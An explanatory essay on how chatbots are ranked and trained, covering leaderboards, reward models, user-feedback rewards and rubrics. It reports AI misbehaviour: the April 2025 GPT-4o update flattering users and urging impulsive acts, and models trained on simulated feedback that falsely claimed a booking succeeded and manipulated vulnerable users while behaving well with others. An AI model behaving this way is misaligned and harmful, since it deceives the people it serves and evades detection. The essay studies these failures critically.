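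Scale AI sells evaluation and training data to AI developers, so it has a similar interest in its own voting leaderboard, SEAL Showdown. On March 4, 2026, SEAL Showdown listed 26 models, each with 7,423 to 23,844 votes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chat model and Gemini 3 Flash shared first place, and three models shared third. If 2% of the GPT-5.2 model's votes were about taxes, its ranking on that topic would rest on about 170 votes.

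Showdown and Arena rank some of the same models in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Showdown in March and below it on Arena in November. Different voters, different prompts or small gaps in the scores could each explain the difference, and the ranks alone don't show which.

### Large gaps and small ones

Whether leaderboards fail to rank models in most domains depends on which models someone wants to compare. On Arena in November 2026, a domain with 2% of the votes would have about 185,000, or 870 for an average model, which gives an interval of about ±27 points. If scores in that domain were as spread out as they are on the overall board, the intervals of all the top 15 models would overlap the leader's. A typical category is about this size, so leaderboards do fail in most domains at what most people use them for, which is choosing the best of the current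 leaders.

A leaderboard for a single domain can still show large gaps between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is 91 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon overall and, according to Arena, costs about a hundredth as much. A gap of that size on tax questions would be easy to see even with 2% of the votes. A company could then learn that the cheaper model loses to the other about 63% of the time, and decide whether the saving is worth it.

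This still relies on voters who can recognize good tax advice. If they can't, the leaderboard may precisely measure style rather than the quality of the advice, and the company would do better to pay an accountant to list what a correct answer must contain.

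## Reward models learned from human comparisons

Training a chatbot requires a score for each answer moments after the model writes it, whereas a company choosing a chatbot for its customers needs one score per model and can wait weeks for people to vote. If a training run produces a million answers and a person takes a minute to score each one, the scoring takes about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

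A usable reward must be defined for every answer the policy might write, however strange. It must also be cheap and fast, and rank answers to the same prompt by quality. An accountant may rank tax answers well, but asking one is slow and expensive. Counting words is instant and free, but longer answers aren't always better.

### Comparing what nobody can specify

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to get such a reward for simulated robots and video games. They argued that it is hard to write a formula for a task like a backflip, and that a simple formula often leads to behavior that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Imitation is also hard, because a person would have to demonstrate the movement by steering all of the robot's joints. But people can recognize a good backflip. Having them score everything the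 robot does would take too much time, so the researchers asked for judgments on a small sample and trained a second model to predict them.

People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually in three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people were more consistent at comparing clips than at scoring them. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make. On eight robot tasks that had a reward formula, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the formula.

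The method depends on people recognizing the better clip, and they sometimes couldn't. In the arcade game Qbert, a policy trained on people's choices never got past the first level. When a computer made the choices using the true game score, the policy eventually did about as well as with ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short Qbert clips were confusing to judge. They also removed the robot tasks' original penalty for using too much force in the joints, because viewers can't see that force in a video.

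Raters have trouble judging factual accuracy, but a chatbot developer can't drop it from the task. Arena's voters, for instance, sometimes chose a wrong answer to a math problem over a right one. If such mistakes are random, a reward model trained on the votes still learns to prefer right answers, though by a smaller margin. But if raters are swayed by a confident tone, the reward model learns to reward confidence, because it is trained to predict what raters choose, and more votes of the same kind make it better at predicting their mistakes.

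Christiano and colleagues let people say that they couldn't compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the training data. This removes some guesses, but only when raters know that they can't tell. The reward model also gets no training on the hardest pairs, although it still has to score answers like them. A developer would do better to pay accountants to compare answers to the tax questions, but the only expert on the letter to the brother is the woman who asked for it.

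### From pairs to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to a wide range of written requests with InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs to compare, and ranking nine gives 36.

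The reward model was itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). For each pair, training lowers the loss

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one. The σ term is the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance of winning, applied to two answers instead of two models.

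For example, say a rater prefers the short apology to the brother, but the reward model gives the short letter 1.0 and the long one 1.5. The predicted chance that the short letter wins is σ(−0.5) = 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the short letter's reward and lowers the long one's. If the rewards become 1.4 and 1.2, the predicted chance rises to 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.60. The strength of the push is one minus the predicted chance, which was 0.62 at the start. It would have been only 0.05 if the short letter had already been 3 points ahead, so the pairs the model gets wrong have the most influence.

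The last step is to train the policy by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the reward model's output minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀, the one trained on demonstrations:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

The developer chooses β, which sets how much drift costs. With β at 0.1, suppose the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write the short letter. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20 = 0.30, which reduces the short letter's reward from 1.4 to 1.1. The long letter, if its probability hasn't changed, still gets 1.2, so training now pushes toward the long letter. The policy with the best average balances the two, with

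π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

A reward lead of 0.2 then multiplies the odds of writing the short letter rather than the long one by e², or about 7.4. Without the penalty, the best policy would write only the answer with the highest reward, however small its lead.

The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from answers like those the raters compared. A policy that drifts far from those answers may find bad answers that get a high reward, which is a form of over-optimization.

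### What InstructGPT showed

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons between the largest versions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Some of the gap arose because GPT-3 was not built to follow instructions. When GPT-3's prompts included text that showed it how to respond, the preference for the largest InstructGPT fell to 71%. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Eight months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way.

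Ouyang and colleagues say that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general. The contractors hadn't written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what users wanted.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on a somewhat different standard from the one it used to judge the result. For the training comparisons, it told contractors to put helpfulness first when that conflicted with truthfulness or the avoidance of harm. In the final tests, contractors were to give priority to truthfulness and the avoidance of harm, which the researchers say is what they really cared about.

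### Why the reward has no zero point

As with Bradley–Terry scores, only the differences between rewards matter, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss. Rewards of 6 and 5 fit the rater's choice between the two letters exactly as well as −5 and −6. So a high reward doesn't mean that an answer is good, and a reward model trained only on comparisons can't show that both answers are bad. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, but a single shift can't set the right level for each prompt.

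This hardly matters for training on a single prompt, because the program compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers, so any constant added to all the scores cancels. It matters more when a developer wants to know which prompts the chatbot handles badly, or when the chatbot should decline to answer.

One solution is to include "I don't know" among the answers that people compare. If raters prefer it to two answers about a drug, the reward model can learn that both are worse than no answer. Arena's "both are bad" votes could also help set a threshold for acceptable answers, though voters' standards rise over time.

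### When raters want different things

Two raters may prefer different letters because they have different families, but the reward model is given only the prompt and the letters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. It includes who the rater is, what instructions they followed, and any passing mood that affected their choice.

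Their main result is that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to an answer picked at random from the set, where being paired with itself counts as a chance of one half. The table shows their example with three answers.

| Answer | Value to users | Average value | Win rates | Borda count |
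|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 0.33 |

Most people prefer A to either B or C, and its average value is more than twice B's. But B gets the highest reward because it beats C so often, and the policy learns to write B. Without C, A would have gotten the highest reward. The reward for a good answer can therefore depend on which bad answers people compared it with.

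Raters who understand this can exploit it. If the 60% who like A best falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C falls from 90% to 30%. B's Borda count drops to 0.40, C's rises to 0.53, and A comes first.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can assign any number to any answer. Real training data won't match this exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, the reward ranks answers by their average value. The ranking can differ from this when some answers divide people more than others.

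"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the developer trains the chatbot on users' choices, it will mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but may deprive poorer students of information they need to afford college.

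No formula can always work out an answer's average value from anonymous comparisons alone, because they don't show how much each person gains or loses. Suppose half of users gain 3 from an answer and half lose 1, compared with not getting it. The vote splits evenly, and users gain 1 on average. If half gain 1 and half lose 3, the vote still splits evenly, but users lose 1 on average.

Developers can at least look for answers that divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues had a reward model give each answer a range of possible rewards, with a probability for each reward, instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons that Anthropic had collected, some judged for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied.

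The test used 187 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data rewarded the harmful answer more than the safe one in 25.1% of cases. When the researchers instead scored each answer at the 1st percentile of its range, that fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on harmless requests fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring answers this way protects against harm, but it would also penalize the Pell Grant advice, which also divides users.

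### How well reward models predict choices

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers and count how often the preferred one gets the higher reward. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose comparisons were used in training, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

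RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests for things like correctness. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested seven reward models that had scored from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2. They used Arena votes about creative and everyday requests that don't call for technical accuracy, leaving out votes that both answers were bad. All seven models scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on these votes. The one with the lowest RewardBench 2 score did slightly better than a model that had scored 12.8 points higher on that benchmark.

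The percentages from the two tests are not directly comparable, because most RewardBench 2 questions have four answers and the Arena pairs have two. But a model's ability to pick out correct answers seems to be a poor guide to how well it predicts people's preferences.

Jia and colleagues attribute the ceiling near 70% to people's tastes, since other studies have found that raters agree only 70% to 80% of the time. In a sample of 50 pairs, two annotators found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases. However, a reward model can sometimes be right more often than raters agree. If people split about 85 to 15 on every pair, two random raters agree 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75), but a model that always picks the majority's choice is right 85% of the time. If people instead all agree on half of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, raters still agree 75% of the time, and 75%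 is also the most a model can reach. Today's reward models could therefore be near the limit or more than ten points below it, and finding out which requires several votes on the same pair.

### Rewards for a particular person

A developer can also give the reward model some of the missing context, so that the reward becomes r(u, x, y), where u describes the user. Jia and colleagues trained reward models that also read a list of criteria, such as a preference for short answers. They used one of these models to rank 12 chatbots from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek-R1 came first for users who want detailed analysis and last for those who want concise answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last for the first group and first for the second.

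The best of these models picked the matching answer about 97% of the time, but the test was easier than real use. GPT-4o had written the criteria after reading both answers, to explain why someone might prefer one of them. Users would have to state their criteria before seeing any answers, and some of those criteria would not distinguish between the two answers.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested models on 2,830 questions from different people about art, lifestyle and society. Each question came with criteria for what the asker wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, though the first kind scored somewhat higher. For meeting the asker's criteria, the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second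 about 1.5.

Without any information about the person, the best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. This is well above chance because some personal criteria, such as practical advice, are things most people want. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage in judging answers it had written. When given the person's criteria, it scored 98% to 99%.

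Finding out a person's criteria is the hard part. Adding the person's past questions to the prompt made reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues did better by training a separate model to turn past questions into a list of likely criteria, which often made reward models more accurate than they were with no history. A personalized reward would still be based on what the person prefers, so it could teach a chatbot to flatter each user in the way that user likes best.

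RewardBench 2 examined whether accuracy on pairs predicts how good a chatbot will be after training, but Ma and colleagues criticize such checks as indirect because the questions were unrelated or the judges lacked suitable criteria. Their own tests used six reward models with a small language model. In one test, the reward model picked the best of 16 answers to each question. In the other, it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. An LLM judge then graded the results using the personal criteria.

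Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts performance in use, but their results are weak evidence for this. The rank correlation was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With only six reward models, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The reward model that ranked first on the benchmark also worked best in both tests, but the least accurate of the six, a 1.8-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, came second in both.

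Reinforcement learning with two of the six reward models also lowered the policy's average grade. The researchers had set the drift penalty to zero, which may be partly why. Accuracy counts all pairs equally, but training pushes the policy toward the answers with the highest rewards, so mistakes about those answers do the most damage.

### Training without a reward model

A developer can avoid reward models by training only on good answers, as OpenAI did in the first stage of InstructGPT. Imitation needs no scores, but the developer still has to choose the prompts and the people who write the answers, and the chatbot learns little about what to avoid. It also has trouble surpassing the people it imitates, who may recognize better answers than they can write. Ouyang and colleagues found that the largest model trained only on demonstrations did clearly better than GPT-3, but the largest InstructGPT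 beat it in 73% of comparisons.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. The developer can put the rest into the loss for reward models and adjust the policy directly:

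loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ) ).

Training on this loss increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. It is simpler than reinforcement learning because the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training. The policy now contains the reward, but the loss and the comparisons are the same, so the problems with hidden context and the missing zero point remain.

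Standard direct preference optimization also uses a fixed set of comparisons, which can become outdated as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem with reward models when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Developers can reduce this risk by collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and training again.

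## Rewarding what users do: ratings, return visits and later outcomes

A developer can try to learn from the reactions of the millions of people who use a chatbot every day, instead of paying raters to compare the model's latest answers.

### Explicit and implicit signals

An explicit signal is a reaction a user gives on purpose, such as clicking thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer. An implicit signal is something a user does for their own reasons, such as coming back the next day, rephrasing a question or leaving mid-chat. A developer can train a model to predict either kind, much as with human comparisons, and use the predicted probability as the reward.

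These signals come from real use in every domain, including those with no expert raters. The woman writing to her brother can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down as easily as anyone. The signals are also plentiful. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, the 18 billion messages a week that people sent ChatGPT in July 2025 would bring in 18 million reactions a week. By comparison, Arena took three years to collect 82 million votes.

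Thumbs also have the zero point that comparisons lack, but like Arena's "both are bad" votes, they may become harsher over time.

Users choose whether to react, so those who do may not resemble the rest. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that reviewers at eBay noticed feedback forms often didn't explain how users themselves would benefit. Meta's heart reactions also cluster in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, so a domain like tax questions may get far fewer than its share.

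Implicit signals don't depend on users volunteering feedback, but they are harder to interpret. Someone who leaves after one answer may have found what she needed or may have given up. Long chats can also be a bad sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This is only a correlation, but a developer who rewarded long conversations would be rewarding messages like these.

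### A lesson rated the same evening

Suppose a pupil has ten algebra problems due tomorrow. One chatbot tutor gives her worked solutions, and she finishes in ten minutes. Another asks what she has tried, gives a hint and lets her struggle, which takes an hour. If she rates the lesson that evening, she may well give the first tutor the higher rating, even though she would do better on the exam three weeks later with the second.

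Return visits could be an even worse reward than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a pupil who copied the answers will be back with the next worksheet, while one who learned the method won't need help with it again. Counting visits over a whole year would help only if pupils who fail the exam blame the tutor and stop using it.

Evening ratings are sometimes right. Some pupils want to learn and will rate the second tutor higher, and a tutor that merely confuses people deserves its low marks. But a tutor that teaches has to point out mistakes, which people often dislike. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared chatbot feedback styles, and most participants' comments about the direct style were negative, with words like "blunt", "rude" and "argumentative". A tutor can point out mistakes politely, so this is only indirect evidence about teaching.

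### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described having to withdraw a model after it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On May 2 it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including changes to memory, fresher data, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

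For example, suppose the main reward scores honest advice about the brother 1 point higher than telling the woman that she did nothing wrong. Two changes to the training each favor the flattering answer by 0.6 points. Honest advice still leads by 0.4 with either change alone, but with both, flattery leads by 0.2 and training pushes the model toward it.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which compare versions by giving the new one to a small number of people. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for a while, but the release process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions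 because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this mistake because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. If flattery gets more thumbs-up ratings, a reward that mistakenly encourages flattery will look like a success in the test.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, ChatGPT's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

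OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would let volunteers try the model early for some releases. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback.

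It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training the same model without those ratings. It said only that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift.

### Whether people prefer flattery

Experiments give better evidence that users reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested eleven language models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every post chosen. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

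The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read one reply to it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot. The chatbot endorsed what roughly half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. The table shows how much the endorsing version changed people's answers on 7-point scales, compared with the disapproving one.

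| After discussing a real conflict | Effect of the sycophantic version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.61 |

Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After sycophantic advice, 50% of the letters included an apology or admission of fault, compared with 75% after critical advice. Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the advice came from a human significantly changed these effects on judgment.

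So a developer who rewarded ratings, trust or return visits would have picked the flattering version. It is harder to say that this version was worse for people in the live chats, because nobody knew who had been at fault in their real conflicts. The experiments also had no neutral version, so they show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not how either compares with the other responses a good adviser could give.

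In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk with three unlabelled versions of a chatbot and choose one to continue with. One version was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, presenting several perspectives without taking sides. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one more often praised its objective advice.

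In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, participants who talked with the sycophantic version every other day kept finding it more helpful than the neutral group found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social lives, 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, though they spent as much time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. Still, the trial is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction, because participants stayed satisfied with the chatbot for weeks while at least one measure of their lives got worse.

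More flattery doesn't necessarily earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the ordinary GPT-5.4 mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

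Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model, perhaps because that model already agreed with users a good deal. But with about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest difference.

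The email task resembles the lesson with the tutor. People expanded their drafts more after feedback from the objective version than after mild flattery, but a grading model scored the final emails no higher. A developer who followed users' ratings would therefore not have made the emails measurably worse, though writing two short emails gave people little chance to learn.

Users may also fail to notice that a chatbot is misleading them, in which case they have no reason to click thumbs down. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with help from a GPT model. The model's default behavior raised their confidence by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The paper also shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational person becomes too confident if the chatbot picks examples that fit the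 person's guess.

Some people notice sycophancy and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT and found that about 10% were positive about it. In another 1.3%, people said it had damaged their trust, because praise for everything is worthless as feedback. People who post about sycophancy are an unusual group, so these figures don't measure how ordinary users would rate sycophantic replies.

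### From simulated users to Meta's hearts

Researchers had studied thumbs ratings as a reward before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, got an error that the user couldn't see, and learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In chats resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward it for doing so.

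When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the model could learn to identify them from clues in their background, manipulate them, and behave properly with everyone else. Mixing in safety training had little effect on the harmful behavior. Having an LLM judge remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The setup made these results likely, because the researchers described the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and had them reward harmful encouragement. It was still surprising that a model with safety training changed so much within a few rounds.

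Han and colleagues have since tested a reward based on feedback from real users. They trained a reward model on 1 million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and gave each version to a random group of users.

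| | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The chatbots became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also said goodbye too early, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. In one example, the version trained with the most weight on hearts kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, which is a problem for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

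Hearts are so rare that the 28% gain means only about 28 more per 100,000 answers. The fall in helpfulness was an average over a whole test set, so users may have lost more than they gained, if the helpfulness score is reliable. That score came from another reward model, trained on expert ratings.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with return visits. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day answers with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But the version with the most hearts raised that share by only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02% if the correlation were causal. It may not be, because friendly people may both give more hearts and come back more often.

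Users also rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is appropriate, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the other two rewards to compensate. They recommend using the heart score only alongside separate checks of safety and factual accuracy.

The side effects Meta found were much milder than the manipulation in the earlier experiments with simulated users. This is only partly reassuring, because Meta's researchers looked mainly at averages and sample conversations, which could easily miss behavior aimed at 2% of users. In those earlier experiments, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed such behavior.

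### Waiting for the outcome, or simulating it

A developer could avoid flattery and false promises by asking for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this should help, with a shopping chatbot as the main example. A rating right after the chat reflects what the customer expects, and a rating after the purchase reflects what happened:

immediate rating ≈ E[ U | what the customer believes after the chat ],

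hindsight rating ≈ E[ U | what happens after the purchase ],

where U is how well the purchase serves the customer. It is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet her requirement. If the purchase does meet it, U is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by what she paid.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If a chatbot falsely claims to have found one, she expects a utility (U) of up to 1 and gives a high rating, although her actual U will be −1. If the chatbot is honest, her U is 0 and she may be disappointed. The honest chatbot therefore gets the higher rating only if she gives her rating after learning the outcome.

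Waiting for real purchases is slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played the customer, chose an item, learned whether it met the requirement and then rated the chatbot. The researchers trained some chatbots on these ratings and others on ratings given before the outcome was known. They then had 200 people try one of the two kinds in ten shopping scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
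|---|---|---|
| People's rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating once they knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average U | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally right after the chat, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have distinguished them. Training on simulated hindsight also improved the model's scores on truthfulness tests unrelated to shopping. Its sycophancy score barely changed, falling from 0.685 to 0.667.

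Shopping suits this method unusually well because nothing the chatbot says changes whether a television has 8K resolution. The simulator can therefore work out the outcome without using the chat, and misleading the customer earns the chatbot no extra reward. The brother's reply, however, depends on the letter. A simulator would have to predict his reaction from it, and training could produce letters that score well in the simulator but don't please the brother.

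Real outcomes avoid that problem, but the first obstacle to using them is delay. An exam or a recovery may come months after the chat, when the developer has already replaced the model.

It is also hard to tell which answers caused an outcome. Suppose pupils' exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If one tutor raises the average by 5 points, a trial with about 140 pupils per tutor has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a single good explanation adds 0.1 points, the same chance of detecting it requires about 350,000 pupils per group. A developer can use later outcomes to choose between two versions of a tutor, but can hardly use them to score individual answers, as reinforcement learning requires.

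Privacy is a further obstacle. To find out whether the brother replied, a developer has to ask the woman or look through her later messages. Many people won't answer, and those whose letters went badly may be the least willing to. If the developer reads her messages instead, it has to keep a record of her family quarrel, linked to her account, for months. For tutoring or health advice, the best evidence is in school and medical records, which few people would want to share with a chatbot company.

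### What developers say they reward

In its account of May 2, 2025, OpenAI listed the questions behind its reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (its published principles for how models should behave), and "do users like them". OpenAI said the relative weights of these signals shape the result, but didn't publish them. The list also predates the models now in use. The Meta researchers did publish their weights, but said of their method, "we do not claim to directly optimize ground-truth user satisfaction".

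Unless developers disclose how much weight each part of the reward gets, outsiders can't tell whether users' approval is a minor correction or the main goal. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed that developers keep a running document for each system, recording what it optimizes, why they chose that, and what evidence would count against the choice. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would have had to write down that it was adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and what result would show this to be a mistake.

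## Rewarding checkable results and written criteria

A developer who doesn't want a chatbot to earn its reward by pleasing people can have a program check its answers instead, by running code on tests or comparing the result of a math problem with the known one. The reward is then

r(x, y) = 1 if answer y passes the check for prompt x, and 0 if it fails.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has greatly improved language models at math and programming.

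### Tests and known answers

Such a reward is hard to game because it depends only on the result. A compliment or a confident tone doesn't change what code does when it runs. The check also takes few resources, and its standards stay the same, whereas those of Arena's voters rose over the months.

Tests can still miss mistakes, and models increasingly write the tests, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out. Suppose the tests for a leap-year program use the years 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year passes all three, although it gets 1900 wrong. But the developer can add 1900 to the tests so that programs with this mistake no longer earn a reward.

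About three-quarters of consumer ChatGPT messages have no such check, and for the rest a check may cover only part of what matters. A tutor that gives the right result would get the full reward even if no pupil could follow its explanation. A program can confirm that the letter to the brother has fewer than 200 words, but it can't confirm that the letter is worth sending.

### A checklist as a reward

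A rubric extends checking to such requests by splitting quality into criteria that a judge can mark one at a time. Teachers have long graded essays this way. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how to turn a rubric into a reward:

1. An expert or a language model writes a list of criteria for the prompt, preferably with a good reference answer at hand.
2. Each criterion gets a weight. Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a likely mistake.
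3. An LLM judge reads the policy's answer and decides whether it meets each criterion.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight.

In symbols,

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j,

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A unit test is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

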